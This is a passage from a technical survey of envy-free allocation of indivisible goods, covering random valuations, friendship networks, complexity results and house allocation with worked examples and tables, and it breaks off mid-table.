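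An envy-free allocation is much less likely to exist if m is not close to a multiple of n. For large n, one probably exists with 2n goods but probably not with 2.5n, so adding goods can make envy harder to avoid. When m is not a multiple of n, some agents must receive fewer goods than others. If Ana has two goods, they are worth at most 2 to her, and three random goods are worth more than 2 to her with a probability of one in six. If she has five goods and Ben has six, the corresponding probability is only one in 720, but there are many pairs of agents, and all of them have to be free of envy. This estimate is only a rule of thumb, because a well-chosen allocation avoids many of these conflicts. The proof rules out all allocations for up to a number of goods proportional to n log n/log log n.

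Manurangsi and Suksompong (2020) proved in *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* that beyond that point an envy-free allocation is likely for every m. Letting the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good is likely to produce one. This settles the question for the basic model, except when m is close to but not exactly a multiple of n. If each agent instead takes exactly one good and the rest stay unassigned, an envy-free allocation goes from unlikely to likely at about 2.72n goods.

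Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025) obtained similar results in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items* when each good has its own probability distribution, so that some goods are generally more desirable than others. Order n log n goods are still enough, and 5n or more are enough if the number of goods is a multiple of n.

*On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations* (Benadè, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) starts from an arbitrary valuation for each agent, not necessarily additive, and randomly shuffles the names of the goods. An agent who needs a matching pair of boots still needs a pair, but chance decides which two goods form it. With n agents, order n² goods can be necessary for an envy-free allocation to be likely. If each agent wants only one particular good, two agents who want the same one cannot both be satisfied. With 23 agents and 365 goods, such a clash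 is more likely than not, as in the birthday problem.

Manurangsi (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations*, proved that for any fixed number of agents, n, an envy-free allocation is likely in this model when the number of goods, m, is large enough and a multiple of n. This holds for valuations of any kind, including non-monotone ones. If n grows too, the theorem requires m to grow faster than n³⁶⁰, which is far more than n². Manurangsi had the central idea, and the AI assistant Gemini found the proofs of two key bounds.

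### Random tastes in sparse networks

All the positive results also apply to friendship networks, because an ordinary envy-free allocation is graph envy-free in every network. The negative results mostly do not carry over. In a ring, an agent whose favourite good has gone to a non-friend does not need two goods to make up for it. If two of 23 agents in a ring want the same good, one of them can have it if they are not friends, and otherwise it can go to someone who is friends with neither.

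Two conditions are still necessary in every connected network of mutual friends. If all values are positive, there must be at least as many goods as agents. In the model with shuffled names, m must also be a multiple of n for the result to cover all valuations. Shuffling does not affect agents who care only about how many goods they have, so these agents have identical valuations and must all receive the same number.

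Beynier and colleagues have a result on random preferences in networks for the case of n agents and n items, with one item each. A fair allocation is very unlikely once each agent has more than a fraction 1/e, or about 37%, of the others as friends. A short calculation shows where this number comes from. An agent with d friends compares d + 1 items, its own and theirs, and its own is the best of them with probability 1/(d + 1). The agents' preferences are independent, so any given allocation is fair with probability 1/(d + 1)ⁿ. There are n! allocations, so the average number of fair ones is n!/(d + 1)ⁿ. For ten agents this gives:

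| Friends of each agent | Average number of fair allocations |
|---|---|
| 2 (a ring) | 61 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 9 (the complete network) | 0.0004 |

The probability that a fair allocation exists cannot be higher than this average number of fair allocations, so with four friends each it is at most 37%. For large n, the average falls towards zero when d is more than n/e. A high average does not prove that a fair allocation probably exists, because a few cases with very many fair allocations could raise it.

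The same kind of calculation gives very high averages for sparse networks with any number of goods from n upwards, including numbers that are not multiples of n. This suggests, but does not prove, that a fair allocation of 2.5n goods would probably exist in a ring. Manurangsi's October 2026 overview of the field covers undesirable items, unequal entitlements, groups and goods that arrive over time, but includes no work on friendship networks. How many goods make a fair allocation likely in a sparse network, when agents can receive more than one, appears to be an open question.

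## How hard it is to find out

Checking whether a proposed allocation is fair is quick in any friendship network, but finding a fair one, or showing that none exists, can take far longer.

### Networks and valuations

The task is to find a complete, graph envy-free allocation or determine that none exists. Bredereck and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of this task depends on the network and the valuations. "Easy" means that a computer can do it quickly, in polynomial time.

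| Valuations | Everyone looks at everyone | Acyclic network | Strongly connected network | Any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical and binary | easy | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| identical | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| binary | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| additive | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The "everyone looks at everyone" column covers ordinary envy-freeness. A method for the last column would have to work on every network, including those that are neither acyclic nor strongly connected.

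An acyclic network makes the problem easier than ordinary envy-freeness, because giving everything to an agent nobody looks at always works. Other networks can make it harder. With identical binary valuations, a divisibility check is enough when everyone looks at everyone, but the problem is NP-hard in an arbitrary network.

The strong version, in which agents must strictly prefer their own bundles, is easy in every network when valuations are identical and binary, because the computer only has to rule out cycles and check whether there are enough goods. But unlike the weak version, it is not always easy in acyclic networks, because giving everything to one agent usually fails. Bredereck and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in acyclic networks with identical valuations, even if nobody looks at more than one other agent, and in acyclic networks with binary valuations.

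### Finding a clique by sharing equal goods

The most surprising entry in the table is for identical binary valuations in an arbitrary network. All goods are interchangeable and all agents agree about them, so the difficulty can only come from the links between agents.

A *clique* is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, and deciding whether a network contains a clique of k points is NP-hard. In their proof, Bredereck and colleagues translate any clique problem into a question about sharing equal goods, so a fast method for sharing goods would also find cliques fast.

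Take a puzzle with four points, P, Q, R and S, and four links, PQ, PR, QR and RS. Does it contain a clique of three points? The translation creates these agents:

1. A root block of 16 agents.
2. A block of 4 agents for each of the four points, 16 agents in all.
3. One agent for each of the four links.

The agents in each block form a one-way ring, so each block is strongly connected and all its members must receive the same number of goods. One root agent looks at P's block, another at Q's, and so on. In P's block, one agent looks at the agent for PQ and another at the agent for PR, and the other points' blocks follow the same pattern. These outside links all start from different agents, so each agent has at most two outgoing links, one around the ring and one to the outside.

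The 36 agents have to share 31 equal goods: 16 for the root block, 4 for each of three points' blocks, and 3 for the links of a clique of three points.

If the root agents got nothing, giving any good to the points' blocks would cause envy. The agents for the links then couldn't get anything either, so no goods would be handed out. Giving each root agent two goods would take 32, and there are only 31. Each root agent therefore gets exactly one, which leaves 15.

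Then no other agent can have more than one good. A root agent would envy any agent in a point's block who had two, and a link agent with two would force agents in the blocks at both ends to have two each. So each point's block takes either 4 goods or none, and each link agent takes one or none. Four blocks would need 16 goods, which is too many. Two blocks would take only 8 and leave 7, too many for the four link agents. Exactly three blocks must therefore receive goods, and the remaining 3 goods must go to three link agents.

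The agent for a link can hold a good only if the blocks at both ends of the link do, since otherwise someone in a block with nothing would envy that agent. The three chosen points must therefore have three links among them, which makes them a clique. In this example P, Q and R form a clique, so a fair allocation exists. Their blocks and the agents for PQ, PR and QR receive goods, while S's block and the agent for RS receive none.

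Replacing the link PR with PS makes the four points form a ring. There are still 36 agents and 31 goods, but any three points have only two links among them. One good is left over, and no complete allocation is fair.

The general proof uses much larger blocks so the same counting works for every puzzle. If the puzzle has n points and m links, each point's block has x = nm agents, the root has x⁴, and there are x⁴ + kx + k(k − 1)/2 goods. For the example, that makes 65,604 agents and 65,587 goods, although 36 agents and 31 goods are enough. These numbers grow only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size, so the translation is quick. One step of the printed proof has each point's block looking at exactly two link agents, when in fact exactly two blocks look at each link agent. The conclusion still holds, because k − 1 chosen points have at most (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 links among them, too few to use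 up the remaining goods.

### When only one quantity is small

In practice, some quantity is often small, such as the number of agents or goods. Call this quantity the parameter k, and let n be the length of the input. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method solves it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f can be any computable function, even a rapidly growing one. A weaker guarantee is n^f(k) steps, which is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2ᵏ · n is about a million, while nᵏ is 10³⁰.

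When there are few goods, the weaker guarantee always holds, because m goods can go to n agents in only nᵐ ways. The stronger guarantee, fixed-parameter tractability in the number of goods, probably does not hold. If each point's block in the clique proof has k² agents, the number of goods is k⁸ + k³ + k(k − 1)/2, which depends only on the clique size k. A fixed-parameter tractable method would therefore also find cliques of size k in f(k) · nᶜ steps, which most researchers believe is impossible. Problems at least this hard are called *W[1]-hard*.

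Having few goods makes it easier to find an ordinary envy-free allocation, where everyone sees everyone, if valuations are binary. Each agent who wants at least one good must get a good it wants, or it would envy whoever holds one. If more agents want something than there are goods, no fair allocation exists. Otherwise, only a few agents matter and the computer can try every case. Removing links from the network never destroys a fair allocation, but it can make one harder to find. An agent may be content with nothing because the goods it wants are out of sight, so the computer has to choose which of many agents to leave out. Bredereck and colleagues prove that this problem is W[1]-hard in the number of goods, even in a strongly connected network where nobody looks at more than three others.

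With identical valuations, the problem is tractable when there are few goods and the network is strongly connected, because no solution exists if agents outnumber the goods of positive value. It is also tractable in any network when there are few goods and each agent looks at only a few others. The strong version is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of goods for every network and all additive valuations. This is because every agent with an outgoing link must hold something, so there can be no more such agents than goods.

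### An integer program for few agents

When there are few agents, the main tool is an integer program, a list of equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Two goods have the same *type* if every agent values them alike, as with two copies of the same book. A type t can be described by a list of values, where t[i] is the value of one such good to agent i. Let #t be the number of goods of type t, and let x(i, t) be the number of them that agent i receives. An allocation is complete and graph envy-free if

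- Σᵢ x(i, t) = #t for every type t, and
- Σₜ x(i, t) · t[i] ≥ Σₜ x(j, t) · t[i] for every link from an agent i to an agent j.

The equations ensure that every good goes to someone, and the inequalities ensure that i does not envy j. Adding 1 to the right-hand side of each inequality gives the strong version, because values are whole numbers.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Bredereck and colleagues print t[j] instead of t[i] on the right of the inequality. This appears to be a slip, since both sides must use the values of the agent who might be envious. In the ring from the previous section, Ana has the telescope, Ben three records, Dan two records and Cleo nothing. Ana wants only the telescope, so the correct inequality for her link to Ben is 1 ≥ 0. The printed one would be 1 ≥ 3, because it compares Ana's value for her own bundle with Ben's value for his, and it would reject a fair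 allocation.

With four agents and two types of goods, this example has eight unknowns, two equations and eight inequalities. If the unknowns could be fractions, giving each agent an equal part of every type would always be a solution. The problem is hard only because the unknowns must be whole numbers.

Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unknowns. Here there is one unknown for each pair of agent and type, so the search is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents and the number of types combined. *Parameterized Complexity of Envy-Free Resource Allocation in Social Networks* (Eiben, Ganian and colleagues, 2023) lists only a weaker guarantee for this combination in its overview table than the integer program gives. *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation Using Parametric Integer Linear Programming* (2020) extends the approach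 to allocations that must be both envy-free in the ordinary sense and non-dominated.

With binary valuations, each of n agents either wants a good or does not, so there are at most 2ⁿ types of good and n · 2ⁿ unknowns. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents, whatever the network. Four agents give at most 64 unknowns, but ten give up to 10,240, and the running-time bound from Lenstra's theorem grows very fast with that number, so for ten agents the result is more a classification than a practical method.

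### Networks close to a tree

*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. It is defined by covering the network with groups of agents, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Any two linked agents must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given agent must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest possible width. It is 1 for a path or a star, 2 for a ring and n − 1 for the complete network of n agents.

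Eiben and colleagues prove that the search takes polynomial time for any fixed treewidth and any fixed number of types of goods, even if the agents' valuations are all different.

A path shows why this works. Suppose 50 agents stand in a row, and each is friends with its neighbours in the row. They have to share 30 pens and 20 books, and each agent has its own values for a pen and a book. A bundle contains 0 to 30 pens and 0 to 20 books, so there are 31 × 21 = 651 possible bundles.

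The computer works along the row. At each point, it stores only the latest agent's bundle and how many pens and how many books have been given out, because no earlier agent is linked to anyone still to come. There are at most 651² = 423,801 such combinations. For each one, the computer tries all 651 bundles for the next agent and keeps those that cause no envy between the two neighbours. This takes about 276 million checks per agent, whereas there are more than 10³⁸ ways to distribute the pens and books.

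In other networks of small treewidth, the computer keeps track of a bag of agents instead of only the latest agent. It works from the outer bags of the tree towards one chosen bag, and records what the agents in the current bag hold and what has gone to agents already dealt with. The number of steps is at most about m^(c·t·w) times the number of agents, where m is the number of goods, t the number of types, w the treewidth and c a constant.

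This is only the weaker guarantee because t and w are in the exponent. Eiben and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in these two parameters, even if agents have few different valuations and nobody can receive more than one good. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the treewidth is small and there are few goods in total, rather than just few types of goods.

### Dense networks with a simple structure

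Treewidth doesn't help when most agents compare themselves with most others, but *clique-width* does for some of these networks. It is the smallest number of labels needed to build a network with four operations: create an agent with a label, place two networks side by side, change every label of one kind to another, and add links from all agents with one label to all agents with another.

The complete network needs only two labels. The construction starts with an agent labelled 1, adds another labelled 2, links the two labels in both directions, changes 2 to 1, and repeats these steps for each remaining agent. Eiben and colleagues give two more examples that need only two labels. In one, agents belong to families and can envy anyone outside their family. In the other, employees can envy only colleagues at their own level or below.

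The search takes polynomial time when the clique-width, the number of types of goods and the number of types of agents are all fixed. As the algorithm builds the network, it keeps track of the goods it has handed out. For each label and type of agent, it also records the least valuable bundle held by an agent of that type with that label, and the bundle this type would like best among those held by any agent with that label. When it adds links from label 1 to label 2, it only has to check that the worst-off agent of each type with label 1 does not envy the bundle its type likes best among agents with label 2, because then no other agent of that type with label 1 will envy an agent with label 2 either.

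The complete network has clique-width 2, so this covers ordinary envy-freeness with few types of goods and agents. Eiben and colleagues left open whether the limit on types of agents is necessary.

A network is also simple if it has a small *vertex cover*, a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link. Eiben and colleagues give the example of a company where pay is secret but the benefits of a few employees have leaked. Everyone can envy those few and nobody else, so they form a vertex cover. The search is fixed-parameter tractable if the vertex cover, the number of types of goods and the largest permitted bundle are all small.

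The method tries every assignment of bundles to the agents in the cover. Every other agent compares its bundle only with those of agents in the cover, so each assignment determines a list of bundles it would accept. The method then removes any bundle that would make someone in the cover envious. Agents with the same list who can be envied by the same agents are interchangeable, so an integer program only has to decide how many of them take each bundle.

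### Combinations that stay hard

Each of the following restrictions leaves the problem NP-hard. In the last two rows, the allocation must also give every good to someone who wants it.

| Network | Valuations and goods |
|---|---|
| two friends | identical |
| star | identical, with values that are not very large numbers |
| some networks of mutual friends | nine types of goods, seven types of agents, one good each |
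| at most two outgoing links per agent | identical and binary |
| strongly connected, at most three outgoing links per agent | binary |
| path of mutual friends | binary |
| some networks of mutual friends | binary, with only two different valuations |

The problem can be hard even on a simple network. A star has treewidth 1 and a vertex cover of one agent, but if its agents have identical valuations, they must divide the goods into bundles of equal value. This is a bin-packing problem, which asks whether items of given sizes fit into a given number of bins, and it is hard when there are many bins, even if the sizes are modest.

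The row with nine types of goods comes from a colouring problem in which linked points must get different colours and each of three colours must be used equally often. Eiben and colleagues use it to prove that the allocation problem can still be hard with few types of goods and agents if the network is complicated.

### Binary valuations and mutual friends

The last two rows come from *On Fair Division with Binary Valuations Respecting Social Networks*, by Neeldhara Misra and Debanuj Nayak, which studies networks of mutual friends. If the agents also have identical binary valuations, the search is easy because it only requires checking which totals the group sizes can make. The clique proof does not apply to these networks because it relied on one-way links between blocks.

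Allowing two binary valuations instead of one is enough to make the problem NP-hard. The proof for paths starts from logical puzzles with true-or-false variables. For each variable, there are two tokens, "true" and "false", and two friends, X and Y. Y wants only a particular pen, while X wants the pen and both tokens. The pen must go to someone who wants it, and if X had it, Y would be envious. So Y gets the pen, and X must take at least one token to avoid envying Y. The token X leaves gives the variable's value.

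A condition such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" becomes another pair of friends. One wants only a particular book, and must get it for the same reason. The other wants that book and the three tokens named in the condition, so it needs at least one token. It can get one only if the corresponding X has not taken it, which means the condition is met. A fair allocation therefore exists exactly when some choice of values meets all the conditions.

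Each token can go to only one agent, so the full proof uses puzzles of a special form in which conditions hardly overlap, with a group of three friends where two conditions share a token. Extra agents, who each want one good of their own, then join all the groups into a single path. The proof depends on the requirement to waste nothing, because otherwise the pen could go to someone further along the path who has no use for it.

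Misra and Nayak also prove that finding such allocations is W[1]-hard in the number of goods and in the size of the vertex cover. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents. They leave open whether a small vertex cover gives at least the weaker guarantee.

Restricting who wants which goods can help more than restricting the network. *Envy-Free and Efficient Allocations for Graphical Valuations* (Misra and Sethia, 2024) studies ordinary envy-freeness when exactly two agents want each good and any two agents have at most one good that they both want. If valuations are also binary, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an envy-free allocation exists.

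### Results from 2025 and 2026

Eiben and colleagues asked whether ordinary envy-freeness is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of types of goods alone. If all agents have the same valuation, this becomes a question about bin packing with few item sizes. Michel Goemans and Thomas Rothvoss proved in 2014 that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of sizes, but the exponent could still depend on that number. *High-Multiplicity Bin Packing is FPT* (2026) proves that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, even when the sizes and the numbers of items are very large.

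This also settles the case of identical valuations in every strongly connected friendship network, because the fair allocations are then the same as in the complete network. The question appears to be open for agents with different valuations.

*Subexponential Algorithm for High Multiplicity Fair Division of Mixed Instances via Stereometry* (2026) treats ordinary envy-freeness with three types of items and agents who may all have different valuations. It represents each bundle as a point in space, with one coordinate for the number of items of each type. Each agent's values define a plane through its own bundle, and the agent is free of envy if no other bundle lies on the better side of that plane. Together, the planes enclose a solid with flat faces. The idea is to check envy only between neighbours, meaning agents whose faces share an edge. This network of neighbours is used to solve the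 problem, whereas a friendship network is part of the problem. It can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, so 100 agents have at most 294 pairs of neighbours, out of 4,950 pairs in all.

*The Complexity of Extending Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) studies how to assign the last k goods, when the others already have owners, so that nobody envies anyone. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by k and the number of agent types, but W[1]-hard when parameterized by k and the number of goods types. The paper assumes that everyone compares themselves with everyone else, which is one possible friendship network. The hardness result therefore also applies to the problem on arbitrary friendship networks, but the algorithm does not automatically extend to them.

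## One item each: houses and neighbours

Economists call the problem *house allocation* when every agent receives exactly one item, although the items may also be desks, shifts or jobs. Agents compare single houses rather than bundles, so they only need to report a ranking of the houses. In this section, all links are mutual and, unless stated otherwise, there are as many houses as agents, so every house has an occupant.

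### First choices

Suppose every agent sees every other agent and nobody ranks two houses equally. If an agent does not get its favourite house, somebody else has it, and the agent envies that person. An envy-free allocation must therefore give every agent its first choice, which is possible only if no two agents share a first choice. With eight agents and random rankings, the chance of that is 8!/8⁸, or about one in 400.

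An agent with fewer friends can avoid envy with a lower-ranked house. An agent with k friends must prefer its own house to the k houses its friends hold, so in a group of n agents it must get one of its n − k best. With eight agents, someone with two friends can be content with their sixth choice, while someone with six friends needs their first or second. An agent's favourite house must go either to that agent or to someone who is not its friend.

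Two friends avoid envy only if they disagree about which of their two houses is better. If they rank all the houses in the same order, one of them will envy the other whichever houses they get.

### Simple networks that are hard, and dense ones that are easy

Beynier and colleagues identified the networks for which a computer can quickly decide whether an envy-free allocation exists when agents have different rankings without ties.

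| Network | Deciding whether a fair allocation exists |
|---|---|
| separate pairs of friends | NP-hard |
| row or ring | NP-hard |
| two separate groups of equal size, all friends within each | NP-hard |
| everyone is friends with all but two of the others | NP-hard |
| everyone is friends with all, or all but one, of the others | easy |
| star | easy |

Separate pairs are hard because they compete for houses, even though nobody has more than one friend to envy. Suppose Ana ranks four houses in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, her friend Ben ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, and both rank all other houses below these four and in the same order. They disagree only about the order of 1 and 2 and the order of 3 and 4, so the pair is envy-free only if Ana gets house 1 and Ben house 2, or Ana gets house 3 and Ben house 4. The pair works like a switch, and each position leaves different houses for everyone else. The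 proof connects many such switches to represent a logical puzzle, much like the proof for binary valuations on a path.

The problem is hard for rows as well as for pairs. To join two pairs, Beynier and colleagues add an agent between them and a new house, which that agent ranks first and all others rank last. The new agent otherwise has the same ranking as one of its new neighbours. These two disagree only about the new house, so the new agent must get it to avoid envy, and the problem for the original pairs is unchanged.

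At the other extreme, when each agent has at most one non-friend, everyone must get their first or second choice. An agent can get their second choice only if their non-friend gets the agent's first choice. Each of these conditions involves at most two either-or choices, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time as 2-SAT. When each agent has two non-friends, agents can also accept their third choice, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

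A star is easy because the central agent must get its favourite house. Each of the others then needs a house it prefers to the centre's, and computers can solve this matching problem quickly. The same idea works for any network with a small vertex cover. The computer tries every way of giving houses to the agents in the cover, and each time solves a matching problem for the rest. With 20 agents and a cover of three, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 attempts. The number grows quickly with the size of the cover, and this growth is probably unavoidable because the problem is W[1]-hard in that size.

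### Choosing where people sit

A manager who hands out jobs may also decide who works next to whom. Beynier and colleagues give an example with five agents in a row and five houses:

| Agent, in order along the row | Ranking of the houses, best first |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ben | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Cleo | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 |
| Dan | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 |
| Eve | 3, 5, 2, 1, 4 |

Cleo and Dan are neighbours and disagree only on which of houses 1 and 2 is better, so Cleo must get 1 and Dan 2. Ben is Cleo's neighbour and prefers only house 3 to hers, so he must get 3. Eve is Dan's neighbour and would envy him unless she got 3 or 5. Ben has 3, so she must get 5. That leaves Ana with house 4, and she envies her neighbour Ben, so no envy-free allocation exists.

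If Ana moves to the other end of the row, next to Eve, the same allocation is fair, because Ana prefers her house 4 to Eve's house 5, and Eve prefers 5 to 4.

Choosing both the agents' places in the network and their houses is NP-hard in general. The proof by Beynier and colleagues uses a group of k agents with identical rankings. No two of them can be friends, so the planner has to find k places with no links among them, which is itself NP-hard. The problem is easy in networks where each place is linked to all the others except at most one. Agents with the same favourite house must sit in places that are not linked, so no solution exists if three agents share a favourite.

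Beynier and colleagues also tested how much the freedom to choose seats helps. They drew 1,000 cases with eight agents, random rankings and a random network in which everyone had the same number of friends.

| Friends each | Fair allocation exists | Fair allocation exists if the planner also chooses seats | Average number of envious agents in the best allocation, seats fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
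| 2 | 72% | 100% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 22% | 100% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5% | 92% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 2% | 49% | 1.95 |
| 6 | under 1% | 7% | 2.44 |
| 7 | under 1% | under 1% | 2.78 |

When each person had four friends, choosing the seats raised the share of solvable cases from 5% to 92%. In the last row of the table, everyone sees everyone, so the choice of seats makes no difference.

Random networks probably overstate how often fair allocations exist. In a further experiment, two agents were more likely to be friends the more pairs of houses they ranked in the same order. Fair allocations were extremely rare, because friends with similar rankings seldom disagree about which of two houses is better. If people mostly compare themselves with others like them, as Festinger thought, this is the more realistic case.

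Sometimes the goods already have owners, and the planner only chooses where each agent sits in the network. *Complexity of Locally Fair Allocations on Graphs* (Varricchione, 2021) studies this problem for agents who may each hold several items. Call two agents compatible if neither envies the other. When the seats come in separate pairs, the planner has to divide the agents into compatible couples, which a computer can do quickly. In a star, the planner only needs to find one agent who is compatible with all the others and put them in the centre. In a row, the planner needs an order in which all neighbours are compatible. This is the same as finding a route that visits every agent exactly once and moves only between compatible agents, which is NP-hard.

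### Total envy when everyone agrees on the values

When no fair allocation exists, a planner can look for an allocation with as little envy as possible, which requires measuring the envy. Madathil, Misra and Sethia (2024) point out in *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation* that allowing envy that disappears once one good is removed does not help, because each agent holds only one good and every allocation would pass.

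Hosseini, Payan and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical House Allocation*, use the total amount. If Ana values Ben's house at 50 and her own at 40, her envy of him is 10. Total envy adds up these amounts over all links, in both directions. When valuations are identical, only the friend with the less valuable house is envious, so the total is

Σ |v(house of i) − v(house of j)|, summed over all links between an agent i and an agent j.

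If five houses are worth 10, 20, 40, 50 and 90 to everybody and the agents sit in a row, sorting the houses by value along the row gives a total envy of 10 + 20 + 10 + 40 = 80. This is the minimum, because the differences in value between neighbours, added up from the house worth 10 to the house worth 90, must come to at least 80. Any unsorted row has more envy. For example, 40, 10, 90, 20, 50 gives 30 + 80 + 70 + 30 = 210.

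In a star, each of the other agents compares itself only with the centre. The total is the sum of the distances from the central value, and the median makes this sum as small as possible:

| House in the centre | Total envy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 160 |
| 20 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 70 = 130 |
| 40 | 30 + 20 + 10 + 50 = 110 |
| 50 | 40 + 30 + 10 + 40 = 120 |
| 90 | 80 + 70 + 50 + 40 = 240 |

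It does not matter who gets which of the other houses. With an even number of agents, either of the two middle values is best for the centre.

A ring has two routes from the cheapest house to the most expensive one. The differences between neighbours along each route add up to at least 80, so the minimum total is 2 × 80 = 160. The planner can reach this minimum with these two houses anywhere in the ring, as long as the values rise along both routes. If everyone sees everyone, all allocations have the same total, because every pair of houses counts once.

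### Minimum linear arrangement

If the houses are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, minimising total envy is the same as an older problem, *minimum linear arrangement*, which is to put the points of a network in a row of evenly spaced places so that the total length of the links is as small as possible. Giving an agent the house worth 7 corresponds to putting a point in the seventh place. Minimum linear arrangement is NP-hard for networks in general, so minimising total envy is too.

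When several separate groups are placed in a linear arrangement, there is always a best arrangement in which each group occupies a block of neighbouring places. Hosseini and colleagues use a network of one pair of friends and one triangle to show that this can fail for houses, because house prices need not be evenly spaced.

Suppose the houses are worth 10, 50, 51, 52 and 90. If the triangle gets the three houses of similar value, its envy is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the pair's is 90 − 10 = 80, for a total of 84. If the pair gets the two least valuable houses instead, its envy is 40 and the triangle's is 1 + 38 + 39 = 78, for a total of 118. Every other division also gives a total above 84. If the houses are worth 1 to 5, however, total envy is 1 + 4 = 5 when the pair gets the two least valuable houses and 4 + 4 = 8 when it gets the least and most valuable.

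Several separate groups can make the problem hard even when each group is easy on its own. Suppose the houses form clusters, and those within a cluster are worth the same. An envy-free allocation exists exactly when the groups can be packed into the clusters without splitting any group, which is the bin-packing problem. Minimising total envy is therefore NP-hard for separate rows of different lengths, although sorting solves each row on its own. With r rows, a computer can try all r! orders of the rows, giving each row in turn a block of houses adjacent in value, so the problem can be solved quickly when there are few rows. For separate pairs, it can be solved quickly however many there are.

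Minimising total envy can be hard on connected networks too. Hosseini, McGregor and colleagues (2023) prove in *Tight Approximations for Graphical House Allocation* that it is NP-hard on trees, even if no agent has more than a fixed number of friends. By contrast, computers can quickly find the best linear arrangement of any tree.

They also study how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the minimum total envy. If the house values are marked on a line, each link covers the stretch between the values of its two agents' houses. Each gap between neighbouring values therefore adds its width to the total envy once for every link that crosses it. In a connected network, at least one link crosses each gap, and at most all of them do. The total envy of any allocation is therefore at most the minimum multiplied by the number of links, which is 99 for a tree of 100 agents.

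For large trees in general, no fast method can do much better than this weak guarantee unless P = NP. The hard cases all involve agents with very many friends. If everyone has only a few friends, a simple method is guaranteed to come within a factor of the best, and that factor grows like the logarithm of the number of agents. The method finds an agent whose removal splits the tree into pieces with at most half the agents each. It gives that agent the most expensive house, gives each piece a block of houses with consecutive values, and repeats this within the pieces. In large random networks, nearly every allocation is close to the best.

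### Two separate pairs

When agents value houses differently, total envy is hard to minimise even in a network made up only of separate pairs of friends, because deciding whether envy can be eliminated is NP-hard. Binary valuations make this case much easier, but a fair allocation may still not exist. *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations* (2026) contains the example mentioned earlier, in which Ana and Ben are friends who both like houses 2 and 4, Cleo and Dan are friends who both like houses 3 and 4, and nobody likes house 1.

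There are 24 allocations, but friends have the same tastes, so it only matters which two houses each pair gets. That leaves six cases:

| Ana and Ben | Cleo and Dan | Envy between Ana and Ben | Envy between Cleo and Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

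The least possible envy is 1.

One spare house is always enough to prevent envy between two friends with binary valuations. Ana values each of the three houses at 0 or 1, so she must value at least two of them equally. Ben takes whichever of those two he prefers, and Ana is just as happy with the other.

This gives a method for any number of separate pairs. The planner serves one pair at a time and, as long as at least three houses are left, can always find two that cause no envy. Only the last pair may have just two houses left, so total envy is at most 1. If an agent has no friends, the planner can serve that agent last. The last pair then has at least three houses to choose from, and nobody envies anyone.

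This is why a fair allocation always exists for an odd number of agents with at most one friend each. For example, if we add Eve and a fifth house that nobody likes, Ana and Ben can have houses 2 and 4, Cleo and Dan houses 1 and 5, and Eve house 3. When the number of agents is even and each agent has a friend, the method may end with envy of 1 when 0 was possible.

The argument depends on binary valuations. If two friends rank three houses in the same strict order, any two of them cause envy.

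### Few types of houses

Flats in the same block may be practically identical, so there may be many houses but few types. Minimising total envy can still be hard. Suppose half the houses are good, half are bad, and everyone agrees which is which. Each link between an agent with a good house and one with a bad house adds 1 to the total, and other links add nothing. The planner must therefore divide the network into halves with as few links as possible between them. This is the minimum bisection problem, which is NP-hard.

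Having few types of houses helps if the network is also simple. With three types and a vertex cover of six agents, an algorithm can try all 3⁶ = 729 ways of assigning types to the agents in the cover and, for each, use matching to find the best way to assign the remaining houses. This works even if all agents have different valuations. Similar methods work for networks of small treewidth and networks that become complete when a few agents are removed. It is unknown whether a fast method exists for the latter when there are many types of houses.

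If all the houses are different, the known exact methods take exponential time, but they are still much faster than trying every allocation, of which there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 agents. In a tree with n agents, if the values are whole numbers of moderate size, the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ (about a million for 20 agents) times a factor that grows more slowly. For forests and rings with arbitrary values, it grows like 4ⁿ, or about 10¹² for 20 agents.

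### Agents, links or amounts

Total envy is only one possible measure. A planner could also count envious agents, count the links along which someone is envious, or look at the agent who is worst off. Madathil and colleagues give an example in which these measures disagree. Four agents all see one another and rank four houses:

| Agent | Ranking, best first | House in allocation A | House in allocation B |
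|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2 | 3 |
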